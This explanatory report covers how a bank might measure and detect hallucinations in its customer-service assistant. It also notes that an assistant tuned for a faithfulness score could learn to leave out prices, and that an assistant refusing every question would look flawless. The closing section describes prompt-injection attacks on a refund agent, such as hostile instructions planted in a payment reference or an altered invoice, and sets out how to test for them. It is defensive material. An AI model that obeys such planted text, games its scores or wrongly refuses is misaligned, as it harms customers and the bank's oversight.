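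A citation is also a claim that a particular document supports a particular sentence. A wrong link seldom costs a customer anything if the $25 fee she was told is correct, but it matters to an employee who opens the card terms to verify the fee and can't find it there. Citing too many documents is also a problem. Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026), in *FinRAG-12B*, had an LLM grade citations from 0 to 100 for a banking model sold by the software company Backbase. The model scored 73, while the general-purpose model they built it from scored 80. They attribute the higher score to the general-purpose model's tendency to cite several passages whether or not they were relevant.

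The missing condition is the hardest case. The passage includes the 4% figure, so a reviewer who only looks for the number will accept the answer. Jiang and colleagues would call an answer "partial" if it omitted key information but was otherwise sound. But here the omission makes the statement false for some customers. A customer with $3,000 would expect $120 a year in interest but would get $30 if the account pays 1% on smaller balances. "The account pays up to 4%" would be true but of little use to her.

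The safe-deposit answer also contains a real figure, but attaches it to the wrong year. One model in the filings benchmark made the same kind of error. The correct percentages were 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but the model swapped them and reported a rise instead of a fall. If the search had returned only an undated page with last year's price, Northmere's assistant could have given the same wrong answer while staying faithful to its source.

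A refusal makes no claim about fees, so it isn't a hallucination under this definition. "Our fee schedule doesn't mention safe-deposit boxes" would be one, because it makes a false claim about the schedule. A refusal can cause anything from a needless phone call to a real loss, for example if the customer wanted to know how to block a stolen card. Northmere should count wrongful refusals separately, because an assistant that refuses every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

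Cho and colleagues do count wrongful refusals as hallucinations, and in one of their experiments this decides which model looks better. They had two models answer the same 404 questions, and another LLM labelled the results:

| What counts as a hallucination | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All five of their types | 53% | 17% |
| The same without wrongful refusals | 7% | 16% |
| The same, also without answers given when the passages held none | 3.5% | 5.2% |

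GPT-4o wrongly refused 186 times and Gemini three times, but Gemini was much more likely to answer when the passages did not contain the answer.

### Why models produce such statements

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns from a large body of text which statements are likely. The researchers ask how well its probabilities would separate valid statements from plausible errors. They label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and apply this rule to an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. If the rule mislabels a share m of the mix, they prove that

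share of errors in the model's own output ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. δ tends to be small after pretraining. V/E is small for facts such as birthdays, where each right date has 364 wrong alternatives. If m is 10% and the other two terms are negligible, at least 20% of the output is wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

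Arbitrary facts are particularly difficult because no pattern connects them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A small bank's fees are similar, since nothing about Northmere implies that a transfer costs $25 and few web pages mention the fee.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. If tests deducted k points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above k/(1 + k), which is 75% for a penalty of three points. Kalai and colleagues want developers to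 change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

The theorem applies to models straight after pretraining, so Northmere can't use it to estimate how often a finished assistant will misread a fee schedule. The theorem is more relevant when the search finds nothing useful and the model must either guess or refuse. Experiments by Katerenchuk and colleagues support the idea that training affects this choice. They trained versions of one model on different data and gave each version 258 questions from three financial institutions, including some that couldn't be answered from the supplied passages. The version trained only on outside data refused 0.4% of the questions. Another version, which had also been trained on unanswerable banking questions, refused 13%. Only 56% of those refusals were correct,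 so it wrongly refused about 15 questions.

### Error rates in financial tests

Tests on financial tables give some of the lowest error rates. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) masked 2,406 figures in the text of annual reports from 453 large American companies and asked models to restore them from the tables in the same reports. Claude Sonnet 4 got 95.6% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%, while the small open model Llama 3.1 8B got 47.5%. The test is probably easier than real work, because the researchers kept only figures that the three leading models all considered answerable. They also stress error rates of 10–20% on the most complex calculations, but that category had only ten items, so the rates for the two best models reflect one and two mistakes.

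Some mistakes were errors of scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". In others, the models misused genuine figures. In one example, a fund bought 90% of a venture that had paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the price and answered $55.9 million. The fund had invested $20.2 million, because the venture had borrowed much of the money. The models could have worked this out from a table.

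The filings benchmark gives much higher rates, but they are easy to misread. Even when given the right passages, GPT-5 failed to give a fully correct answer to about 57% of questions. Three LLM graders, one of them GPT-5 itself, found factual errors or contradictions in 15% of its answers about one passage, 24% of those about several years and 29% of those comparing companies. Nearly all the other answers that fell short were incomplete but contained no such errors.

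These results don't transfer directly to a fee assistant, because its questions are usually simpler. Katerenchuk and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a score of 0.90 out of 1 on their bank questions about topics such as loans and branch hours. It scored 0.24 on FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings from 2023, although the two scores may not be strictly comparable. FinanceBench is an early benchmark, included here mainly to show how much scores depend on the task.

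*A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, published in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, reports a pilot in which the hallucination rate fell from 14.2% to 3.1% after structured controls were introduced. The pilot used 100 excerpts from public risk documents and a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so neither rate describes a current system. Since 14.2% of 100 isn't a whole number, the rate can't be a simple count of excerpts with an error. It may be based on individual claims or averaged over several runs.

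Even the newer tests use models from 2025 or earlier, and current models probably make fewer errors. Benchmarks of deliberately written errors can't be used to estimate how often models make them. PHANTOM, for example, pairs faithful and hallucinated answers about company filings. According to Chen and colleagues, its creators classified 81% of its hallucinations as misrepresentations of the source and 18% as unverifiable. Those shares reflect how the creators generated the errors, and a live system may have a quite different mix.

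### Error rates in live services

Cho and colleagues also report on a field test of a RAG service deployed by a financial company. Human assessors read 2,265 answers and flagged 960 for errors, including poor handling of attacks and answers that needed trimming. Domain experts then inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 gives an estimated hallucination rate of 21.9% across the 2,265 answers.

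The estimate assumes that the 526 uninspected errors resembled the inspected ones and that the assessors missed no hallucinations. The confirmed cases alone make up 9.9% of all answers. If every uninspected error had been a hallucination, the rate would be 33%. Wrongful refusals account for only 11 of the 224 cases, so they hardly affect the result.

The most common fault was an invented detail, with 73 cases. In another 65, the assistant answered even though the passages did not contain the answer. Only 22 cases involved wrong numbers, so a bank that checked only whether fees and rates matched its documents would have missed most of the hallucinations in this service.

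The company did not release the conversations because they were proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the labels. This is a reason to be cautious about any rate a bank or vendor reports for its own assistant. The rate also depends on whether it counts false claims or answers that contain them. If 2% of claims are false and each answer makes three independent claims, about 6% of answers contain a false claim.

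Ordinary service statistics are a poor measure of hallucination. Katerenchuk and colleagues compared their model with an older one on 3,297 customer queries at a large American credit union. The share of queries resolved without a human agent rose from 77.4% to 84.5%. But a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for a human agent, so her query may count as resolved.

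## Detecting unsupported answers in retrieval systems

Customers who believe a wrong answer rarely report it, so Northmere has to look for unsupported statements in the answers themselves. A RAG system makes this easier because the software can record which passages it put in the prompt. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark of altered financial texts, reports that models did substantially better when they could compare a text with its original, and that their verdicts were unstable without it.

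### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual method splits an answer into claims, checks each claim against the retrieved passages and divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. An LLM normally does the splitting and checking. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, published the prompt they used to grade a family of financial models. The grading model receives the question, the answer and the passages, and then works as follows:

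1. It breaks the answer into factual claims of at most 120 characters.
2. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous (unclear or only partly supported), and quotes up to two short pieces of evidence.
3. It divides the supported claims by all claims to get the support rate. The contradicted and unsupported claims, divided by all claims, give the hallucination rate.
4. It converts the support rate into a score. A rate above 0.90 earns 5, above 0.75 earns 4, above 0.50 earns 3, above 0.30 earns 2, and anything lower earns 1.

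Suppose a customer asks Northmere's assistant what happens if she goes overdrawn. The search finds the help page on overdrafts but not the fee schedule, and the model guesses the fee:

| Claim in the answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Northmere sends a text message when the balance falls below zero | Supported |
| The customer can switch off overdrafts in the app | Supported |
| Branch staff can also switch them off | Supported |
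| She can link a savings account to cover a shortfall | Supported |
| An overdraft costs $20 | Unsupported |

The support rate is 4/5, or 0.8, so the answer scores 4 out of 5. But the fee is really $30, and it may well be what she most wanted to know. The answer would get the same score if the fee were right and the assistant had invented the claim about branch staff. Padding the answer with six more harmless, supported claims would raise the rate to 10/11, or 0.91, and the score to 5, even though the fee would still be wrong.

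One remedy is to weight each claim by the harm an error would do:

weighted support = Σ (w × s) / Σ w

Here w is a claim's weight, and s is 1 if the passages support the claim and 0 if they don't. If the fee has a weight of 6 and every other claim a weight of 1, the overdraft answer's weighted support is 4/10, or 0.4, and its score falls to 2. If the only unsupported claim were an invented one about branch staff, the weighted support would be 0.9 and the score would be 4. The bank has to choose the weights itself, and the method provides no way to decide whether a fee should count six times as much as another claim or twenty times as much.

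A stricter rule is to fail any answer that contains an unsupported amount, rate or date. Adding supported claims then can't offset the error, and nobody has to justify a choice of weights. But a good answer also fails whenever the grading model misreads a correct figure. That seems acceptable while a fee assistant is being tested, because staff can review the failed answers.

In the published prompt, an ambiguous claim lowers the support rate, but Caillaut and colleagues count ambiguous claims as supported in the faithfulness figures they report. If the claim about linking a savings account were ambiguous, the overdraft answer would have a support rate of 0.6 and a reported faithfulness of 0.8.

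The grading model can also be plainly wrong. In one example from Caillaut and colleagues, a document gave net cash from operating activities as $5,641 and $9,108, without saying which year each figure belonged to. One model answered "$5,641", which matched the reference answer, and got a faithfulness score of 0.20. Another gave $9,108 in a full sentence and got 1.00. Caillaut and colleagues attribute the low score to the short form of the first answer. An answer with a single claim shouldn't be able to score 0.20, so the grading model presumably split the figure into several claims. A bank should read a sample of the claim lists as well as the scores.

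### What the RAGAS measures test

Faithfulness alone doesn't show which part of a system failed. RAGAS, a toolkit that uses an LLM as the grader, adds measures for the search and for the relevance of the answer. *Ragas* (2023) introduced the approach, and *ragR* (2026), an implementation for the statistical language R, uses the four measures that are now most common:

| Measure | Formula | What it tests |
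|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Supported claims in the answer / all claims in the answer | Whether the model kept to the passages |
| Answer relevance | Average of cos(q, qᵢ) | Whether the answer addresses the question |
| Context precision | Σ (Pₖ × vₖ) / number of relevant passages fetched | Whether the search put relevant passages first |
| Context recall | Claims in the reference answer that the passages support / all claims in the reference answer | Whether the search found everything needed |

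To measure answer relevance, an LLM reads only the answer and guesses which questions could have led to it. The software then compares the embedding of each guess, qᵢ, with that of the real question, q, using their cosine, cos, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. An LLM that reads "An overdraft costs $20" would guess something like "How much is an overdraft?" If the customer had asked about overdraft fees, this answer would score high even if the price were wrong, while a reply about opening hours would score low.

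For context precision, vₖ is 1 if the passage at rank k is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and Pₖ is the share of relevant passages among the first k. If the search returns five passages and those at ranks 1 and 4 are relevant, the score is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. If the relevant ones are at ranks 4 and 5, it is (0.25 + 0.4)/2, or about 0.33.

Context recall requires a reference answer, so Northmere can compute it on its reference set but not for most live questions. The 2023 version of RAGAS included context relevance, the share of retrieved sentences needed to answer the question, which doesn't require a reference answer. It detects a search that returns too much unneeded text, but not one that misses the fee schedule.

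Reading faithfulness and recall together helps to locate a fault. Take the overdraft answer again, with a reference answer that contains the same five claims but the right fee of $30:

| Fault | Faithfulness | Context recall |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the fee schedule | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The model misread the current schedule | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The search returned last year's schedule | 1.0 | 0.8 |

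If the system retrieves last year's schedule, the answer still gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1.0. Low recall is the only sign of the problem, and it appears only if somebody has corrected the reference answer. On live traffic, the bank would see only the faithfulness score.

Software that compares each claim with one document at a time would reject a correct claim that needs two documents. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) compared claims this way because its model couldn't take in all the documents together. If the refund agent tells a customer that Northmere overcharged her by $15, for instance, checking the claim requires both her transaction record, which shows the $40 charge, and the fee schedule, which lists the $25 price.

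*Bypassing Document Ingestion* (Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues, 2026) shows that faithfulness and correctness can differ widely. The paper's system fetched company data from the vendor LSEG and answered 990 questions about company financials. The answers averaged 90.4% on RAGAS's groundedness score, which measures how closely an answer follows the supplied data, but only 69.7% of them matched the reference.

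Context relevance didn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well either. Among the 668 questions with highly relevant data, 73.8% of answers were right, compared with about 61% for the rest (calculated from the reported figures). The grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of rounding or formatting, which accounts for part of the gap between groundedness and accuracy. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, both wrote and graded the answers, and a stronger grader would probably make fewer such mistakes.

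Changing the grading model can change a faithfulness score by more than many real improvements would. Caillaut and colleagues ran RAGAS on their models with two different grading models. One of their models averaged 0.67 for faithfulness with the first grader, 0.78 with the second, and 0.85 with their own prompt. Northmere therefore can't compare two vendors' faithfulness scores unless both vendors used the same questions, prompt and grading model.

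### Matching figures against the source

Ordinary software, with no LLM, can extract every amount, rate and date from an answer and search for each one in the retrieved text. This check takes very little computation and gives the same result each time, but the software must treat "$1.5 million" and "$1,500,000" as the same amount.

An answer can be unsupported even when its figure appears in the source, because the figure may describe something else. Northmere's schedule lists a price of $60 for a safe-deposit box, but for 2025. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) therefore extracts the value, unit, period and entity from each numerical claim and matches them against cells in the source's tables. The safe-deposit answer would fail this check because its period doesn't match.

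Some correct figures appear nowhere in the source because the model calculated them. If a company's table lists revenue of $500 million and costs of $188 million, its gross margin is (500 − 188)/500, or 62.4%. Searching the source for "62.4%" finds nothing, and an LLM that only compares wording has little evidence for checking the figure. Guo and colleagues' system selects a formula from a library of 47, takes the inputs from the table, repeats the calculation and accepts a difference of up to 0.5% for rounding. It would reject an answer of 64.2%, which has two digits swapped. Guo and colleagues report that detectors that treat every claim alike miss 43% of the calculation errors that need this kind of check.

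Recalculation fails when the search hasn't retrieved all the inputs. In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts ran 1,847 queries on the system and reported 27 hallucinations that it had missed. Of these, 56% were calculations whose inputs were outside the retrieved text. The count includes only errors that the analysts noticed, so the true number may well be higher.

The right tolerance depends on what the number is for. Mansouri and colleagues note that a rounding error of 0.1 may be harmless in a percentage but not in an amount expressed in billions, where it is $100 million. For a price on Northmere's fee schedule, the tolerance should be zero. In Guo and colleagues' tests, hedges such as "approximately" accounted for 52% of the false alarms, and figures that a company had later restated accounted for another 31%.

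Numeric matching suits a fee assistant because many of its answers contain a price. But it should supplement other checks, because wrong numbers were only a small part of the hallucinations that Cho and colleagues found in a live chatbot.

### Small trained detectors

Checking every claim with a large language model is slow and can cost as much as running the assistant. A bank can instead train a smaller model for this task. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) adapted BERT-style encoders, small models that classify text rather than generate it, to long documents. The adapted encoders outperformed LLM-based detectors and ran much faster.

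Guo and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to check claims, using 3,200 financial examples that GPT-4o had labelled. Their whole system costs about $0.003 per query, compared with $0.047 when GPT-4o does the checking. The trained model checks nearly every claim within 0.34 seconds, while GPT-4o can take about 6 seconds.

Labelled data is the larger expense. Zhang and colleagues observe that manual labelling takes a lot of resources and can hardly keep up with changes in how models behave. Labelling the examples with a large model is cheaper, but the small model then learns the large one's mistakes.

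Guo and colleagues tested several kinds of detector on 1,200 financial questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o or the still older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are hallucinations, recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, and F1 is a single score that is high only when both are high:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
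| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 69.4% | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| HHEM, a general-purpose trained detector | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
| FActScore, which checks claim by claim | 74.2% | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| FinGround's trained detector | 92.7% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o, from which that detector learned | 94.1% | 95.9% | 95.0% |

Guo and colleagues built both the top-scoring detector and the test. They write that experts annotated the test set, but elsewhere they describe the 91.4% as agreement with GPT-4o's labels. The detector scored 90.8% against experts' labels on 200 of the examples, which is more reassuring. Its lead over SelfCheckGPT and HHEM shrank to 10–12 points when those two also received financial training data and the same retrieved passages.

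The trained detector's recall fell to 71.4% when a wrong value was within 5% of the right one, as when a savings rate of 4.2% is misstated as 4%. Exact matching would catch that error if the software read both figures correctly.

The Cho and colleagues benchmark contains 808 Korean dialogues about finance, half of them with a hallucination that an LLM inserted and people then reviewed. Because the two halves are equal, the published scores also reveal how often each detector flagged a sound answer:

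| Model used as detector | Hallucinations caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 61% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 88% |

Llama caught the most hallucinations only because it flagged nearly everything. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Still, the differences between them are a good reason to ask for both columns.

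Cho and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 2,624 automatically generated dialogues. In a harder test that included judging refusals, this detector labelled 90% of cases correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-5. The training data included a short rationale for each label, and without these rationales the detector's accuracy was 82%. The training and test documents came from different institutions, which is encouraging for a bank that wants to train on one set of documents and use the detector on another. But similar software inserted the errors in both sets, so part of the gain may come from learning to recognise the kinds of errors that software produces.

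Almost every model did worst on refusals. The trained detector labelled 75% of them correctly, and GPT-5 63%. The commercial models usually caught wrongful refusals, but they often marked justified ones as faults too. If Northmere used such a detector, it could penalise its assistant for correctly saying that the passages don't contain the answer.

Average scores hide large differences between kinds of error. Chen and colleagues had an LLM write hallucinated answers about company filings in nine categories and ran an LLM-based detector on them. The detector missed 5% of the false regulatory claims and 7% of the wrong numbers, but 38% of the reasoning errors and 47% of the errors in a general category modelled on an existing benchmark. Answers whose wording differed more from the correct answer were harder to catch than answers with a small edit. This finding is not directly comparable with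 Guo and colleagues' apparently opposite result for small numerical errors, because Chen and colleagues compared the wording of whole answers and Guo and colleagues compared the size of two numbers.

The detector's overall accuracy was 80.2%. About 89% of the answers in the test were hallucinations, so flagging every answer would have been more accurate. A revised prompt raised accuracy to 95.6%, but in that test the detector received the correct answer along with the source. A bank doesn't have the correct answer to a live question, so it couldn't use the detector this way.

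The existing benchmark is *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025), which tests detectors on long company filings. Models without special training had serious difficulty, and training on similar data helped. Scores on PHANTOM may still overstate a detector's ability. Chen and colleagues found that the benchmark's hallucinated answers average 77 words and its faithful ones 35, so a detector could do fairly well by flagging long answers without reading the source.

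Extra material in the prompt can mislead a detector too. Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *FinReflectKG*, built a test of 755 annotated examples for systems that give the model both text and facts from a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, adding noisy facts from the graph cut most detectors' scores, by as much as 84%, and LLM graders gave more weight to the graph's facts than to the text. If Northmere keeps its fees in a database as well as in documents, an outdated database entry could make the detector accept a price that contradicts the current fee schedule.

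### Comparing repeated answers

Some methods check an answer without comparing it to a source document. They ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ, on the assumption that a made-up detail, such as a fee, will be different each time. SelfCheckGPT (2023) compares each sentence of an answer with several other answers to the same question and treats a sentence as suspect if the others don't support it.

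Semantic entropy, also from 2023, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "$20" and "twenty dollars" count as one. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p × ln p

with the sum over all groups. If the assistant gives the overdraft fee as $20 six times, $30 three times and $25 once, H is about 0.90. If all ten answers agree, H is zero. The bank sets a threshold and treats answers above it as unreliable.

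Generating ten answers costs roughly ten times as much as generating one, and comparing them adds to the cost. A bank could reduce the cost by testing only a sample of questions, or only questions for which the search found no good passage. These methods should be most useful when the search found no good passage, because the model is most likely to guess then.

Methods that compare repeated answers can't detect an error that the model repeats, as happened in Şenol's conversations. With last year's schedule in the prompt, all ten answers would be $20, so the entropy would be zero. Alansari and Luqman note that uncertainty-based methods often fail when a model is confident in a wrong answer, and that consistency checks have trouble with subtle factual errors. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, SelfCheckGPT had the lowest F1, and on calculated figures it scored 18.9 points below the detector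 that redid the arithmetic.

### Returning only approved answers

Northmere could avoid most of these checks by not letting the model write answers. *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends customers either an answer that people have approved in advance or a fallback such as "I don't know". The software finds the approved question closest to the customer's. Five LLMs then each decide whether its answer fits, and a small trained model combines their votes, giving more weight to LLMs that tend to be right about similar questions. The customer gets the answer only if the estimated chance of a match is high enough.

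Such a system can't invent a fee, but it can choose the wrong approved text. A customer who asks how to cancel a transfer might receive instructions for cancelling a card. Hong and colleagues tested this with 10,020 approved answers and 82,606 simulated questions. Half of the questions resembled an approved one but asked for something else:

| Who decides whether the answer fits | Accuracy | Wrong matches accepted |
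|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 55.7% | 61.3% |
| Majority vote of five small LLMs | 60.2% | 49.2% |
| Debate between LLMs | 59.7% | 1.1% |
| RAL2M | 70.7% | 13.9% |

The debate accepted very few wrong matches because it rejected almost everything. Its precision and F1 imply that it accepted only about 7% of the valid matches. The same calculation gives about 56% for RAL2M, so many customers would get the fallback even when the bank had an approved answer. Northmere might see better results, because the test used general and medical questions and no bank data, and real customers don't set out to ask misleading questions.

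RAL2M needs five LLM calls per question, and the bank must also label training data. With only 5,756 training questions, RAL2M was less accurate than a simple majority vote. Hong and colleagues expect a service in a single field to need far fewer examples than their mixed test did, but they didn't test this.

Staff must also write the approved answers and keep them current. An approved answer that gives the old overdraft fee is as wrong as a generated one, but it is easier to fix because staff can search the approved answers for every mention of the fee. It would make sense to use approved answers for predictable questions where an error would be serious, such as those about fees or stolen cards, and to let the model answer the rest.

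### Omissions and thresholds

A claim-by-claim check covers only what the answer contains. If the assistant left the fee out of its overdraft answer, the remaining four claims would all be supported, so the support rate would rise from 0.8 to 1.0 and the score from 4 to 5. Tuning the assistant to raise this score could therefore teach it to avoid mentioning prices. A bare refusal makes no claims, so its support rate is 0/0 and the bank has to decide separately how to count it.

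Caillaut and colleagues measure omissions with a second prompt, which compares the answer with a reference answer:

completeness = correct claims / (correct + incorrect + missing claims)

Without the fee, the overdraft answer has four correct claims and one missing, so its completeness is 0.8. This score can be misleading if the reference answer is wrong. When Caillaut and colleagues graded the reference answers in their test sets for faithfulness, the references scored 0.14 to 0.21 lower than the models' answers. The researchers conclude that the references contained more hallucinations. Some references probably scored low just because they were short, like the "$5,641" that the grading model marked down, but either way a bank should check its reference answers before relying on them.

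A threshold that works on one set of answers may be useless on another. Chen and colleagues measured the share of three-word sequences in an answer that also occur in the source. In PHANTOM, the median was 0.34 for hallucinated answers and 0.55 for faithful ones, so flagging answers below about 0.44 looks reasonable. Even there, this threshold would wrongly flag many faithful answers, because they ranged from close copies of the source to free paraphrases. In the answers that Chen and colleagues generated themselves, the averages were 0.27 for hallucinated answers and 0.32 for faithful ones, both well below the threshold, although these answers were also about company filings.

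Northmere's documents differ more than that. A fee schedule is a table of short entries, while account terms are long sentences full of conditions, so a good answer about the terms will paraphrase much more. Changing the model can also make detection less accurate. Guo and colleagues found that their detector's F1 fell by 3 to 4 points on answers from models it hadn't seen in training. Northmere should therefore have staff label a sample of its own answers for each type of document, use those labels to set the thresholds, and do this again when it changes the model.

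## Prompt injection and adversarial testing

Faithfulness checks test whether the retrieved text supports an answer. If an attacker wrote part of that text to control the assistant, an answer that follows the attacker's passage can still get a perfect score. A bank needs testers who act as attackers to find out whether this could happen.

### What counts as prompt injection

Many auditors and software buyers take their definitions from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose guidance has no legal force. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its list of the ten main risks for LLM applications on August 3. Prompt injection ranks first, as it did in the previous edition. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, summarises OWASP's definition of a prompt injection as an input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer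 did not intend.

This definition does not require bad intent. The input can come from a legitimate user as well as an attacker, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. If a customer uploads two letters, the second asking the bank to disregard the first, and the assistant disregards its own standing instructions instead, that is an injection even though she meant no harm. Taken literally, the definition would even cover an oddly worded question that leads to a wrong fee. That is too broad for a bank that wants to count attacks, so it should count only text that makes the model depart from its operator's instructions.

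In direct injection, the user, or somebody with the user's access, supplies the text. For example, a customer might type a message that leads the refund agent to grant a refund against Northmere's rules. In indirect injection, the model takes in outside text that the user neither wrote nor saw, such as a document, an email, a web page or the reference line of a payment. The user is often the victim. For example, a stranger could send a Northmere customer one cent with hostile instructions in the payment reference, and the agent would read them when the customer next asked about her transactions.

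A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get content that the model's safety rules forbid, such as instructions for forging an identity document. OWASP's first list, in 2023, tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks, according to SC Media. The current edition treats jailbreaking as one form of direct injection. The difference still matters to a bank because a jailbreak gives the attacker forbidden text, while other injections can let the attacker move a customer's money or see their data.

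Data poisoning is the corruption of data that a model learns from or that a system relies on. OWASP lists it as a separate risk from prompt injection, and according to the National Law Review, so does the OCC's framework of November 2026. The two can overlap in a document store. A planted help page with a false fee is data poisoning, and if the page also contains an instruction to the model, it is an indirect prompt injection too.

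These examples from Northmere show why the bank should keep the terms apart, since each problem calls for a different repair:

| Event | Term | Where to look for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's message gets her a refund that the rules forbid | Direct injection | The rules built into the refund tool |
| A user gets the assistant to explain how to forge a document | Jailbreak | The model's safety training and output filters |
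| A line in a merchant's letter sends a refund to another account | Indirect injection | The accounts that the refund tool can pay |
| Somebody adds a page with a false fee to the document store | Data poisoning | The list of people who can edit the store |
| The model quotes the branch price for an online transfer | Honest misreading | The model, the prompt or the layout of the page |

### Why text in a document can act as an instruction

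Ordinary software keeps commands apart from data. When Northmere's payment system saves a reference line, it can use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the value to the database separately. The database stores whatever the sender typed as a value and never runs it.

An LLM has no strict separation between instructions and data, because it receives instructions, messages, passages and tool results as one run of text. Software can put markers around each part, and developers can train a model to give more weight to the operator's instructions than to text inside a document. But this training only changes the probabilities of the next tokens, so it can make the model very unlikely to follow a stranger's instruction but can't rule it out.

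Training the model to disregard every instruction in a document would not solve the problem, because customers often send documents for the bank to act on. An agent that pays invoices, for example, must take the amount, account number and due date from the invoice. If an attacker changes the account number, the invoice still looks normal, so the agent needs another way to check which accounts it may pay.

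Some injections also outlast the conversation in which they arrive. If an agent saves notes about a customer, a hostile instruction can end up in those notes and affect every session that uses them. A hostile page planted in a document store can also persist, and it can affect all customers.

### How a bank builds an adversarial test

Northmere's testers would start by listing everything the refund agent reads and everything it can do. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, treats anything on the first list that an outsider can write to as a possible entry point. For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

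| What the agent reads | Who can write to it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | The customer | A refund that the rules forbid |
| Uploaded letter or receipt | The customer, or whoever sent it to her | A refund to the wrong account |
| Payment reference | Anybody who sends her money | A false statement in the agent's reply |
| Help pages | Staff and suppliers | Wrong treatment of many customers |
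| Notes from earlier conversations | The agent | An old attack takes effect again |

OWASP's 2026 edition adds images and audio as routes for prompt injection, so a photograph of a receipt can be a source of attack just as a typed letter can. HackerDNA advises testers to begin with indirect injection and leave jailbreaks in the chat window until last, because jailbreaks tend to be the least valuable findings. That order is sensible for an agent that moves money, but a bank whose assistant can only chat would have more reason to test the chat first.

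The testers then state each harm as a condition that software can check, rather than something as vague as "the agent behaves unsafely". For example, a program can compare the payment record with the list of a complaining customer's accounts to check whether a refund reached an account she does not own.

*AgentDojo* (2024) is an early benchmark that many later studies use. In its banking tests, an agent has 11 tools in a simulated bank. The 144 test cases pair each of 16 legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, with each of nine attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The software places the attack in data that the agent will read during the task, then inspects the simulated accounts and the record of tool calls.

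*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) uses the same banking tasks to study leaks of personal data that the agent sees while it works. A leak can occur without changing an account balance, so the test has to examine what the agent sent and to whom.

Each of Northmere's test cases would combine an entry point, a harm and an ordinary customer request. People can write the cases, or an LLM can generate variants for people to review. The testers run them on a copy of the whole system that has the real instructions, document search and tools but invented customers.

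Testers also have to run each case several times. An attack that works 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing in all of ten runs, and about a 4% chance of failing in all of thirty.

Finally, the testers score two things: whether the attacker reached the goal and whether the agent still did the customer's task. Suppose Northmere runs 40 cases ten times each:

| | Customer got the right refund | Customer did not |
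|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal reached | 6 | 2 |
| Attacker's goal not reached | 352 | 40 |

If each run counts as a test case, the attack success rate (the share of adversarial cases in which the attacker reached the goal) is 8/400, or 2%. The agent completed the customer's task in 358 of the 400 runs, or 89.5%. If it completes 95% of the same tasks when there is no attack, then some attacks kept it from completing the task even though the attacker didn't reach the goal. Task completion is measured alongside attack success because an agent that refuses everything would look best on attack success alone, as it would on hallucination rate.

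An attack can partly succeed, for example if the agent opens a stranger's account but sends no money. Respan's software records such attempts as partial. A bank that uses a similar category should decide before the test whether partial results count towards the attack success rate. Otherwise, two teams could report rates of 2% and 6% from the same runs.

### One attempt and fifty

A low success rate for one attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

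1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes fifty attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. If Northmere stopped the attacker after three attempts, the chance would be about 6%. A cap on attempts is easy to apply to messages from one customer but harder to apply to payment references, which can come from many accounts.

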